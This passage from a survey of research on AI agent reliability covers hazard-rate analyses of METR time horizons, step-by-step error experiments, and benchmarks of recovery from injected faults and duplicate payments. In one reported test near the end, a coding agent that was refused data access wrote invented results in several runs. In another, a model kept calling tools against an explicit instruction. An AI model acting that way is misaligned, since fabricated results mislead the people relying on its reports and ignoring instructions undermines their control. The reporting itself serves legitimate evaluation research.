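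Zhao shows mathematically that every log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less is exactly a mixture of constant-hazard curves. In Zhao's model, a log-logistic curve with slope β is compatible with any a from β upwards, where a is the Weibull shape of the hazard within a single task, as distinct from the shape κ of the average curve. If the slope is 0.8, the hazard within each task could fall (a = 0.8), stay constant (a = 1) or rise steeply (a = 2). All three cases would give identical success rates at every task length, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

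The same limit applies to Hamilton's fits. A fitted κ of 0.6 shows only that a is at least 0.6. Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard, with different hazards for different tasks. A Weibull fit to the results gave a shape of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's values for the leading models. The reported decline in hazard could therefore come entirely from differences between tasks, though the objection doesn't establish that it does.

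The cause doesn't matter to someone who only wants the average success rate on varied tasks, but it does matter for improving agents. Hamilton suggested that developers should train models to lower their hazard as a task goes on, as people seem to. But if the human curve is flat because METR's testers differed in skill, there may be no such human ability for models to imitate. The cause could also matter to someone deciding whether to give the second half of a long job to a fresh copy of the agent. Switching might help if risk builds up during the job, but hurt if the agent becomes safer as it becomes familiar with the task.

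### What pairs of runs add

Under some assumptions, repeated runs can separate the two explanations, because they show how much tasks of the same length differ. Zhao's method uses pass^2, the probability that two runs both succeed.

If a task's hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour version is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour version, because both involve two hours of equal risk. If the hazard rises during the task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so a single two-hour run is less likely to succeed than two one-hour runs are to both succeed. A single run with the same chance of success as the pair would then have to be shorter than two hours. If the hazard falls, it would have to be longer than two hours.

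In Zhao's model this holds for the average over tasks too, however much they differ in difficulty:

pass^2 at length t = S(2^(1/a) × t)

An analyst can therefore draw both curves, measure how far the pass^2 curve lies to the left of the single-run curve, and solve for a. If the hazard is constant, the curve shifts by a factor of exactly 2. The hazard rises if a is above one and falls if a is below one.

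By the same reasoning, if the hazard were constant, the horizon for succeeding in all of four runs would be a quarter of the ordinary one, a ratio of 4. Merlet Echavarría's ratio is only 2.33, which Zhao converts to a 1/a of about 0.61. A value below 1 suggests a rising hazard, though Merlet Echavarría did not study hazards within tasks.

### The result on METR's data

Zhao applied the method to METR's original suite (TH1.0) and the enlarged version (TH1.1). A model counted as "frontier" if Zhao's fit gave it a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. The table shows how many frontier models had a 95% interval for 1/a entirely below one. Such an interval points to a rising hazard.

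| Data used | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, only tasks that people actually completed and timed | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

For Opus 4.5 on TH1.0, the estimate from different batches is 0.43, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.79. This means that succeeding twice at a task was about as likely as succeeding once at a task 1.35 times as long. With a constant hazard, the longer task would have to be twice as long.

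None of the intervals in Zhao's main analyses lay entirely above one, so the repeated runs provide no evidence that hazards fall within tasks. Zhao notes that this result doesn't rule out a decline.

The evidence for a rising hazard is much less secure in TH1.1. No frontier model's interval for 1/a stayed below one when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, or only tasks with estimated times. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also moved. The median 1/a over all eligible models was 0.66 for the full set, 0.78 for the measured tasks and 0.98 for the estimated ones. Errors in the human times or differences in the kinds of task at each length could be responsible, but Zhao could not tell which.

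The method also assumes that two runs of a task are independent once the task's difficulty is taken into account. Anything else that makes the runs agree looks like a rising hazard. Using only pairs of runs from different batches removes part of this problem, but a cause common to all batches would remain. Such a cause would have to be fairly strong to move a frontier model's estimate to a constant hazard by itself, with an extra correlation between runs of at least 0.26 in TH1.1 and 0.57 in TH1.0.

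Difficulty must also vary by the same amount at every task length, and METR's choice of which tasks to rerun must not distort the comparison. Rerunning harder long tasks more often, for example, could distort it. In two of Zhao's examples of such selection, a constant hazard produces estimates of 1.14 and 1.73 instead of 1. Both errors make the hazard appear to fall, but other patterns of selection might make it appear to rise.

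The result also depends on the assumed shape of the success curve. Zhao shows that the direction of the result holds even if the hazard within a task doesn't follow a Weibull formula, but the estimator still relies on METR's log-logistic formula for the average curve. Without that formula, the intervals were so wide that every one included a constant hazard. The formula also doesn't account for the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. If difficulty rises unevenly, a single value of *a* for the whole range may not describe any part of it well.

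Zhao's fits also differ from METR's, most noticeably on the older suite, TH1.0, which gives the clearest result. For Opus 4.5 on that suite, Zhao estimates a 50% horizon of 132 minutes and a slope of about 1, while METR published a horizon of 289 minutes and figures that imply a slope of 0.6. On TH1.1, Zhao's horizon for the same model is 294 minutes, close to METR's. The two suites share 155 tasks, so agreement between their results is not independent confirmation.

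Even if the statistics are right, a rising hazard needn't mean that agents deteriorate as they work. That interpretation assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR's data can't test this assumption because it doesn't include the same task at two lengths. A two-hour task might instead be harder from the first minute, for example because it involves a larger program. In that case, a value of a above 1 would mean only that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people.

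The paper is a single-author preprint from November 2026. Zhao states that AI assistants, mainly Claude, did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote and checked the code, drafted the text and reviewed the proofs, and that he checked the proofs and results. Readers can accept the negative result with little reliance on that work, because it follows from long-established mathematics and the two-group example shows the effect. The claim that hazards rise deserves more caution until someone else repeats the analysis.

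### Three accounts of the same failures

Pranay Mahendrakar's preprint *Three hazards under one horizon*, posted to the Zenodo repository in October 2026, tries to reconcile the competing accounts. As Zhao summarises it, Mahendrakar argues that a constant hazard, a step-by-step account of failure and METR's log-logistic curve describe different levels of the same data. A single task could have a constant hazard while the average over many tasks follows METR's curve. An agent could also become less accurate from step to step even though its average success curve looks like one with a falling hazard.

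According to the preprint's full title, which account is right barely affects the trend in 50% horizons but affects every forecast at high reliability. The four curves with a 600-minute horizon show how large the difference is.

Suppose an employer wants an agent with a 99% horizon of one hour, and every horizon keeps doubling at the same pace. Reaching that horizon would take slightly under three doublings on the exponential curve, about five on the log-logistic, and about six on the Weibull with shape 0.65. At seven months per doubling, the wait would be roughly one and a half to three and a half years, depending on the curve. The agents would have the same 50% horizon throughout.

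Mahendrakar recommends that evaluators publish the distribution of success rates on individual tasks, measured over repeated attempts, as well as an average curve. This would show how much of an apparent decline in hazard could come from differences between tasks, but not whether an agent gets worse as it works. To test that, Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on a task and on shortened versions that stop partway through, so that the length changes while the task stays the same.

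## Experiments that count errors step by step

Some experiments test directly whether a model makes more mistakes late in a task than early, which METR's data can't show. Researchers give a model the plan and all the knowledge it needs, have it repeat one simple operation many times, and score every step. Only the number of steps varies. Most of these experiments test a language model in a plain chat, without tools, and they measure task length in steps instead of the time a human would need.

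### From step accuracy to a number of steps

Step accuracy, written p, is the probability that an agent gets a single step right. Suppose that p is the same at every step, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that one error ruins the task. The chance of completing N steps is then p^N. Setting this equal to a success rate s and taking logarithms gives N ln p = ln s, so

N = ln(s) / ln(p)

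| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% | Steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

This is Ord's constant failure rate, counted in steps instead of minutes. When the error rate is small, halving it doubles the number of steps an agent can complete at every success threshold.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. An agent needs a step accuracy of 91.7% to complete an 8-step task half the time, 95.8% for 16 steps, 97.9% for 32 and 98.9% for 64. Each doubling requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the last, so a chart of step accuracy flattens while the number of steps keeps doubling.

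### Keeping a running total

To test the assumptions behind the formula, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one or more of the words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Because the model was given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), the task tested only execution.

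The researchers first tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on one word per turn. The models had to answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Its average step accuracy over those 15 turns must have been about 95.5% or lower. At a constant 99%, it would not have reached that point until turn 69.

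Larger models stayed accurate for more steps, although the task needs no knowledge beyond the dictionary. Models made almost no errors when the researchers tested looking up words and adding pairs of numbers separately. Accuracy declined slowly when a model only had to add a given number to its own total, and faster when it also had to look the number up. The difficulty seems to be keeping the total up to date while doing something else.

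Models that reason in writing before they answer did far better. The researchers measured the most words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 words for OpenAI's GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 failed beyond six words. If GPT-5's step accuracy were constant, it would make about one error in 9,750 steps and could add only 98 words with 99% success. These are 2025 models, and the frontier models had only 20 to 50 trials each.

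### Errors that lead to more errors

Step accuracy fell as the conversation went on, and Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations. Long conversations might be harder for a model regardless of their content, or a model might be more likely to err when the conversation contains its own earlier errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

They separated the two by replacing the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share of the answers was wrong, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. A step counted as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong.

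When the history contained only correct answers, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect with the same error-free history. But accuracy fell in both large and small models as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. A plausible cause is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, which makes further mistakes more likely when the text already contains many.

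This effect did not appear in Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trained these models to get the answer right instead of continuing the pattern. The experiment also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to their old answers.

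Old answers are easy to ignore in this task because the dictionary and all the words stay in the conversation, so a model can in principle recompute the total from the beginning. An agent that has overwritten a file often can't start again. Reasoning may therefore give less protection in work where an error changes the agent's surroundings.

Simpler remedies had mixed results. Asking an ordinary model to work step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) did not remove the effect. Asking a model to check its previous total at every turn helped Gemma3 early on, but the checks filled its context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic errors while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped considerably, but this works only when the latest total is all the model needs from the past.

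### Later experiments

A wrong value can persist without causing any new mistake. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B (reasoning off) a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step, the model received a record, added two numbers, copied a code, increased a counter by one and reported whether it had seen the code before. The counter was right at all 8,000 steps across 20 runs.

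In a separate test, Serval raised the counter by 10 at around step 100. The model kept counting from the wrong value in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later record, the model returned to that count within two steps in all 20 runs. Sinha and colleagues' scoring method would count no new errors in the uncorrected runs, because the model still added one correctly at each step, whereas Serval's method counts every line after the change as wrong. Step accuracies from two studies are comparable only if both score the steps after an error in the same way.

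The counter was also easy to disturb. A block of irrelevant text before each record caused at least one counter error in every 400-step run, while any effect on the additions was far smaller. In a later set of 200-step runs, the same block caused counter errors in 15 of 20 runs, and a reminder at every step eliminated them. A single reminder after the first error kept the counter correct for at least five steps in 8 of 15 runs, but it went wrong again in 4 of those 8. The experimenter, who knew the true count, supplied the reminders, whereas a working agent would need its own reliable record.

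Serval also found that errors in spotting repeated codes rose from 0.19% of steps in the first half of the task to 1.1% in the second. But some repeats in the second half were of codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, and few or no repeats that far apart could fit in the first half. As the run went on, the model did not miss more repeats at distances of 5 and 40 steps, but it increasingly reported new codes as old ones. An error rate can therefore rise because later steps are harder, even in a task that looks uniform.

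Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and two Gemini 2.5 models on shifting letters along the alphabet, adding long numbers and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. In all 19 combinations of model and task they analysed, success fell more sharply with length than a constant error rate per step would produce. The length at which success fell to 50% ranged from 7 to 344 steps.

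When success falls sharply as outputs get longer, short outputs are more reliable than a constant error rate would predict. On the steepest of the 19 fitted curves, the model reaches 80% success at about two-thirds of the 50% length, and 99% at about a tenth. With a constant error rate, those fractions would be a third and a 69th. The 99% figure is uncertain because several formulas fit the data about equally well. METR's curves mostly fall more gradually, but they average over much more varied tasks.

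Hou and colleagues marked only whole outputs as right or wrong, so their data show that the average error rate grows with the length of the output, but not that later steps are more error-prone than earlier ones. Splitting the work raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's 50% point on the quantum task from about 80 steps to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit because it made mistakes when it put the pieces back together.

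Evidence on newer models is less direct. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into the conversation history of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (released in 2026). They report that performance fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. In further tests on small open models, it fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. But the models had to answer the same question that the planted answer addressed, so they could fail by copying it, whereas the earlier errors in Sinha and colleagues' experiment belonged to other steps.

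Mistakes can also spread within a single piece of reasoning. In *TopoBench*, a 2026 benchmark of spatial puzzles, researchers replaced the correct beginning of a model's reasoning with one that committed too early to a wrong path. Accuracy on one puzzle type fell by 20.8 percentage points, though the easiest puzzles were unaffected. *FoE* (2026) describes how models reuse a wrong value or assumption as they reason, and finds that their corrections often change the wording but leave the error in place. Reasoning may therefore protect a model from errors in its earlier answers but not from errors in the reasoning itself.

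The most recent models still do worse on longer sequences. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write programs that simulate 3D scenes, and in some scenes a chain of events has to work mechanically. On one task, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high with 13 stages as it did on short chains. Its score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold. The benchmark doesn't separate execution from planning, so its scores can't be converted into per-step accuracies.

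### A "geometric law" that doesn't match its projections

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* defines its geometric law with the same formula as above. If each step succeeds with probability r, a task of H steps succeeds with probability about r^H. This curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of the 36 model-task combinations. But the paper's projections for longer tasks don't follow from its reported average r of 0.61.

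| Steps | Success projected in the paper | 0.61 raised to the number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42% | 2% |
| 15 | 36% | 0.06% |
| 30 | 30% | under 0.0001% |
| 100 | 24% | effectively zero |

The paper doesn't explain the difference. No other single value of r would fit either, since 42% at 8 steps implies a step accuracy of about 90%, and 24% at 100 steps implies 98.6%. The projections may average r^H over all the models and tasks. If about a quarter of those combinations had a step accuracy very close to 1, the average would level off near 24% however badly the rest did. Such an average would be a poor measure of any one agent, and a step accuracy couldn't be reliably inferred from it.

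The paper's most realistic task also fits the law poorly. An agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at 2 and 4 links, 87% of the time at 8 and 13% at 16. If its accuracy per step were constant, 87% at 8 links would imply 76% at 16. The published percentages look like fractions of about 15 runs, so each is imprecise, but chance can hardly explain the gap between 76% and 13%. Most of the nine models tested were from 2024 or earlier.

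Within long runs, average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. The paper presents this as a rising failure rate, but it also reports that agents rarely recovered after an error. If one wrong balance makes all the later balances wrong, accuracy will fall over the run even if the agent doesn't become more likely to make new mistakes.

Shortening the context made success fall faster as tasks got longer in this study, whereas it helped in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. The tasks differ, and some required the agent to track several values at once. Shortening the history removes old errors, but it can also remove earlier work the agent still needs.

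### Voting on every step

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried to make each step reliable enough for a very long task. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but almost never with many more.

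Their system, MAKER, assigns each move to a separate agent, which receives only the information needed for that move. The system samples several answers and accepts one when it is k votes ahead of every other. It also throws out malformed answers, because an error in format often accompanies an error in reasoning. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to a single rival, the accepted move is right with probability

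1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The table applies this to votes that are right 99% of the time.

| Required lead (k) | Error rate per move | Expected errors in 1,048,575 moves | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | effectively zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | effectively zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Reaching a lead of four takes only slightly more than four votes per move on average, so raising the required lead increases the number of votes far more slowly than it reduces the error rate. MAKER completed all the moves without an error, and the researchers found that fairly small models without reasoning were good enough. One perfect run is still compatible with an error rate of about 3 per million moves, although only one run in twenty would be perfect at that rate.

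Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If votes on a step are right only 40% of the time and the rest all agree on one wrong answer, requiring a lead of four votes lowers accuracy to about 17%. The votes must also be reasonably independent, or the same mistake will win repeatedly.

Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only marginally improved performance on the running total. Their votes at each turn came from one model, Gemma3 12B, reading the same long history, so any error in that history could have influenced all the votes. MAKER's agents never saw the earlier conversation. The comparison suggests that much of MAKER's success came from dividing the task into such small steps, though the two studies also used different tasks and numbers of votes.

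### What artificial tasks leave out

Most work doesn't come divided into steps. Meyerson and colleagues decided in advance what counted as a step, and they leave open how a system could find a good division by itself. An agent repairing a program has to choose what to do next, and a poor early choice can make every later step useless, even if the agent carries each one out correctly. There may also be several good plans, so an agent that departs from the expected one isn't necessarily wrong.

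Real agents also have tools. An agent could write a short program that keeps the running total or solves the Towers of Hanoi perfectly, replacing thousands of error-prone steps with a few. Sinha and colleagues reply that much reasoning is too loosely defined to turn into a program, and that calling the right tools also takes reliable execution. They regard progress on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

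They also looked for self-conditioning in failed agent runs that others had annotated. About 20% of failures on GAIA resembled it, as did 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. These estimates are rough because the researchers had to judge from descriptions of repeated mistakes and could not rerun the agents with the earlier errors removed.

### What repairing errors would add

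The step formula treats every error as final, but agents can sometimes notice a mistake and fix it. Let e be the error rate per step and r the share of errors that the agent repairs before they do damage. Only e(1 − r) of steps then end in a lasting error, and the number of steps at success rate s becomes

N = ln(s) / ln(1 − e(1 − r))

An agent that makes errors on 1% of steps and repairs none has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. If it repairs 80% of its errors, the lasting error rate falls to 0.2% and the task length at 50% success rises to 346 steps. The length at 80% success rises from 22 steps to 111, and at 99% from 1 to 5. Repairing 80% of errors therefore has the same effect as making a fifth as many errors, and repairing 90% would double these longer lengths.

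These figures assume that repairs take no extra steps and never do harm. If the agent also wrongly "corrects" one good step in 500, its 50% point falls from 346 steps to 173. Errors left in the context may also make repair harder. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small coding models that saw their own failed program often wrote nearly the same one again. The smallest model scored 6.1 percentage points lower when asked to reflect on the failure than when it started afresh. If errors in the context cut the share repaired from 80% to 40%, the 50% point would fall from 346 steps to 115.

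Some errors can't be repaired, such as a payment to the wrong account. If one error in ten is of this kind and the agent repairs all the others, it will complete 693-step tasks 50% of the time, but will reach 99% success only on tasks of 10 steps or fewer.

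## Recovery from planted faults

An agent's ability to repair its own errors strongly affects how long a task it can finish, but this ability is hard to measure in ordinary runs because each agent makes different errors at different points. Experimenters therefore add errors on purpose, called injected faults, such as making a tool return a failure. Every agent then faces the same fault at a known point, and the same task without the fault serves as a control.

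The harm done by planted faults varies widely. Most agents score near the maximum on the Princeton fault-robustness measure, but in other experiments planted faults reduced agents' successes by anywhere from a third to more than three-quarters.

### Functions that stop working

Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, gave agents 830 questions about databases and a library of 4,450 functions for answering them. The agents had to search the library, read the documentation and write code that called the functions. Every question had at least two solutions. For example, an agent could list the people who report to a manager called Shelley by calling a single function, or by looking up Shelley's staff number with one function and passing it to another.

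The researchers disabled whichever correct function the agent tried first. The disabled function returned a message that it was unavailable and that the agent should try a different one. The researchers counted an agent as having recovered if it still reached the right answer.

| Model | Accuracy without the fault | Accuracy with the fault | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 42% |
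| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 45% |

Llama 3.1 lost the fewest percentage points, 19, but only because it had the lowest accuracy without the fault. Gemini led GPT-4o by 11 points without the fault and by less than 3 with it, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones but no more resilient.

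Much of the difficulty was in finding another route. In 53–66% of the failed runs, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Qwen 2.5 received only the three functions relevant to a question, the fault hardly affected it. The second route may also have been harder to find than the one the agent tried first, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure only how well agents change their plans.

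When no working solution was left, Llama 3.3 often gave up before its budget ran out, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying.

### Errors written into recorded runs

Huang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CRITICTOOL*, scored how agents responded to a fault, which a final answer doesn't show. They took correct recorded runs, cut each one off at a random step, inserted an error there and had the model under test continue from the altered history. The error could be an unsuitable tool, a tool that doesn't exist, a wrong or missing argument, or an outside failure such as a timeout. GPT-4o wrote many of the errors, and people discarded about four-fifths of the resulting examples.

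After a wrong call, the model had to recognise the mistake, name its type and make the right call. After an outside failure, it had to retry a limited number of times, then move on to another part of the task or stop and ask the user for guidance. Some histories contained no error, to identify models that change steps that were already right.

GPT-4o had the highest overall score, 69 out of 100. It scored 86 for choosing the right tool after a mistake but only 21 for retrying a call after an outside failure. The overall score hardly reflects that weakness, because retrying counts for 5% of it, while moving on or stopping counts for 45%.

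These weights also affect the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56, below the older GPT-3.5's 61, although it was better at both recognising and correcting wrong calls. Its score was lower because it often kept repeating calls that couldn't succeed. If only the scores for wrong calls count, with their original weights, Claude leads by about 76 to 66. A single recovery score can therefore hide which kind of problem an agent handles well. The models in both studies are several generations old.

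### A payment that goes through without a confirmation

Calling an unavailable function again wastes time but does no other harm. Repeating an action that has already taken effect can be costly. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, give the example of an agent that renews a subscription:

1. The agent asks a payment service to charge an account 1,200.
2. The service takes the money.
3. The connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout.
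4. The agent's scaffold sends the same request again.
5. The service takes another 1,200.

The agent would see the same timeout if the payment had never gone through, so it can't tell from the message alone whether to retry. A test that checks only whether the subscription is active would miss the second charge. According to *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026), the scorer of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, accepts a duplicated refund. UndoBench logs every action that takes effect, and an agent counts as recovered only if it completes the task with nothing missing or done twice.

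Programmers usually prevent double charges with an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when a request is retried, so the server recognises the retry and doesn't charge again. In UndoBench's main study, which used two small Llama models, all the renewals succeeded when there was no fault. When the confirmation was lost and the scaffold simply retried up to three times, 40% of renewals recovered and 60% produced duplicate charges. With keys, every renewal recovered.

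A key works only if the server checks it, and only three of the 12 test workflows used a service that did. Over all 12, keys raised recovery from 43% to 53%, a difference that could be due to the choice of workflows. A later test used two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. Their combined recovery rate was 97% when every service checked keys, compared with 33% when only some did. The models were the same in both conditions, so most of the failures in the 33% condition came from the services and the retry policy.

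Recovery requires finding out whether the first payment went through, as well as preventing a second. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) compares two designs after a lost or delayed response. Neither repeated an action in 100 trials. The design that only blocked duplicates left the outcome uncertain in all 100, while the one that also established what had happened recovered in all 100.

UndoBench's lost-confirmation test can't fully separate these abilities, because the action has always taken effect before the connection drops. An agent that never retries can therefore do well. In a follow-up test, the scaffold checked whether an action had taken effect before retrying it. Seven of the 12 workflows offered no way to check, so the scaffold didn't retry. All these cases counted as recoveries. If the payment had failed, the same policy would have left the subscription unpaid.

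### Recovery relative to success without the fault

An agent that fails after a fault might have failed anyway. UndoBench therefore runs each task in pairs, with the same settings and random seed, and plants the fault in only one run of the pair. Let Cᵢ be 1 if the agent succeeds without the fault in pair i and 0 if it fails, and let Fᵢ be the same for the run with the fault. The recovery rate is

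Σ CᵢFᵢ / Σ Cᵢ

In the main study, agents succeeded without the fault in 2,406 of 2,880 pairs, or 84%. In 1,124 of those 2,406 pairs, they also succeeded with the fault, a recovery rate of 47%. Dividing by all 2,880 pairs would give 39%, but it would count tasks the agent couldn't do even without the fault as failures to recover.

The newer models did no better with plain retries. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 81% of tasks without the fault but recovered in only 21% of those tasks when the fault was planted. GLM-5.2 completed 77% and recovered in 22%. These rates depend heavily on the choice of the 12 workflows. The 95% interval for Gemini's recovery rate runs from 3% to 44%, and repeating the same workflows more often would hardly narrow it.

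The recovery rate can mislead if reported without the ordinary success rate. It leaves out every task that an agent can't do, so a weak agent could score well by recovering on a few easy ones. Success without the fault may also be partly luck. If an agent completes a task in 80% of independent runs, a second run will fail 20% of the time even without a planted fault. For that agent, a recovery rate of 80% would mean that the fault did no damage.

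### Before, during and after the action

The best response to a fault depends on when the fault occurs. Sah and colleagues tested the two newer models on four workflows in which a fault could occur before an action took effect, partway through it, or after it but before the confirmation arrived. The table shows the recovery rates.

| Response to the fault | Before | Partway | After |
|---|---|---|---|
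| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a key, where supported | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then retry if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Retrying is usually enough when a fault occurs before anything has changed. A half-finished action is much harder to repair, and even checking the current state before retrying helped in only one of the four workflows. There, the agent found that the new version of an online service was already in place, so it could direct traffic to it. In another workflow, an interrupted command had left a lock file that blocked further commands, and the agent remained stuck because the check didn't remove the file.

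### Errors among parallel tool calls

Agents often make several tool calls at once, and an error in one can spoil others that depend on it. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) gives a model a partly completed plan, the latest tool results and at least one error to find. The model writes a diagnosis and a revised plan. The 10,626 examples cover 14 types of error, such as a missing argument, a redundant call or a subtask that starts before its inputs are ready. Some errors come from real runs, and the researchers injected the others. At the easier of two levels, the error is in the latest round of calls, while at the harder level, errors have spread or accumulated over several rounds.

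ParaRecover measures recovery in two ways. Pass@1 is the share of examples in which the agent completes the task after adopting the revised plan. The process score averages the scores on 15 criteria that cover the plan's structure, the diagnosis and the changes to the plan. Another language model grades 13 of the criteria, and its grades exactly matched human grades 81% of the time.

Process scores varied far more between models than Pass@1 did. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest process scores, 69 at the easier level and 67 at the harder one, with a Pass@1 of 94–95%. GPT-4o mini scored only 42 and 37 for process, but its Pass@1 was still about 89%. No model had a Pass@1 below 88.8%.

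Models generally lost the most points for how they changed the plan. One criterion is the fewest rounds that could complete the task divided by the number the agent used, with failures scored as zero. Qwen3-8B completed 92% of the tasks but scored 37 out of 100 on this criterion, so its successful runs took very roughly two and a half times as many rounds as necessary.

Pass@1 is the more useful figure when extra calls are harmless and use few resources, as with ParaRecover's simulated tools. But if an extra call can charge a customer again, an agent that reaches the goal by repeated attempts isn't reliable. A high Pass@1 also doesn't show how much the errors lower the agent's success rate. Measuring that would require running it on the same tasks without the errors.

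### How the failure message reaches the agent

A model can respond differently to the same failure depending on where the error message appears in the conversation. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested this on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each failure called for one of three responses: repeating the call after a temporary outage, correcting an argument named in the error message, or stopping and telling the user after an error the model can't fix, such as a refusal of access.

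A failure message normally arrives inside the tool's result. When the message described a temporary failure, five of the first six models tested repeated the call at most 37% of the time. When the researchers deleted the failed call and restated the error in the user's message, the same five models responded correctly to temporary and correctable errors almost every time.

But deleting the failed call made some models keep going when they should have stopped. When Llama-3.3-70B hit an error it couldn't fix, it stopped correctly in 95% of cases if the error message stayed in the tool's result, but in 2% if the researchers deleted the failed call and added a note that retrying would not help. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message, the model stopped every time. After the researchers deleted the failed call, a smaller Llama model called more tools in all 60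 cases, despite an explicit instruction not to.

The other models performed about the same with either way of delivering the note. Without the two Llama models that failed to stop, the average gap was at most 0.2 percentage points. No single format is therefore best for every model, and a recovery score depends on both the model and the scaffold that passes on its errors.

Woo and colleagues also built software that detects failures and adds advice in a new user message. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with planted tool failures, it raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7–8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, which scores the final state after a longer series of requests. The software has to infer the kind of failure from the wording, and it gave the right advice for only 30% of ToolMaze's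 explicit errors.

In a small test with a coding agent, a data service refused access. Without the software, the agent wrote a file of invented results in 5 of 12 runs. With the software, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and invented nothing.

The notes contain advice, so these experiments partly measure whether a model follows instructions rather than whether it can diagnose a failure. Advice to retry is also dangerous after a lost payment confirmation, and Woo and colleagues recommend retrying only for calls that are safe to repeat.

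### Faults that announce themselves

Most planted faults give the agent a sign that something is wrong, such as an error message or a missing reply, but an agent's own mistakes often give no such sign. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), a benchmark of natural errors, gives the example of an agent that turns on roaming for the wrong phone line and receives a success message.

Results from planted-fault benchmarks suggest that models have more trouble recognizing errors that produce no obvious sign. In CRITICTOOL, an unsuitable tool called with valid arguments may return a normal result, and models often overlooked the mistake. Guan and colleagues broke down two models' results by type of error, and both models scored lowest at diagnosing redundant calls, which usually cause no visible failure.

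An agent can therefore have a high recovery rate after planted faults and still repair few of the errors it makes itself. Suppose an agent notices only half of its own errors and repairs 80% of those. It then repairs only 40% of all its errors. If any unrepaired error ruins the task, the agent can complete only about a third as many steps as it could if it noticed every error.

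## Recovery from an agent's own mistakes

A natural error is a mistake that an agent makes on its own during a task. To compare how several agents recover from the same natural error, researchers save a checkpoint of the conversation and the state of the files or databases just after one agent's mistake, then restart other agents from that point. The restarted agents usually receive no message indicating that something went wrong.

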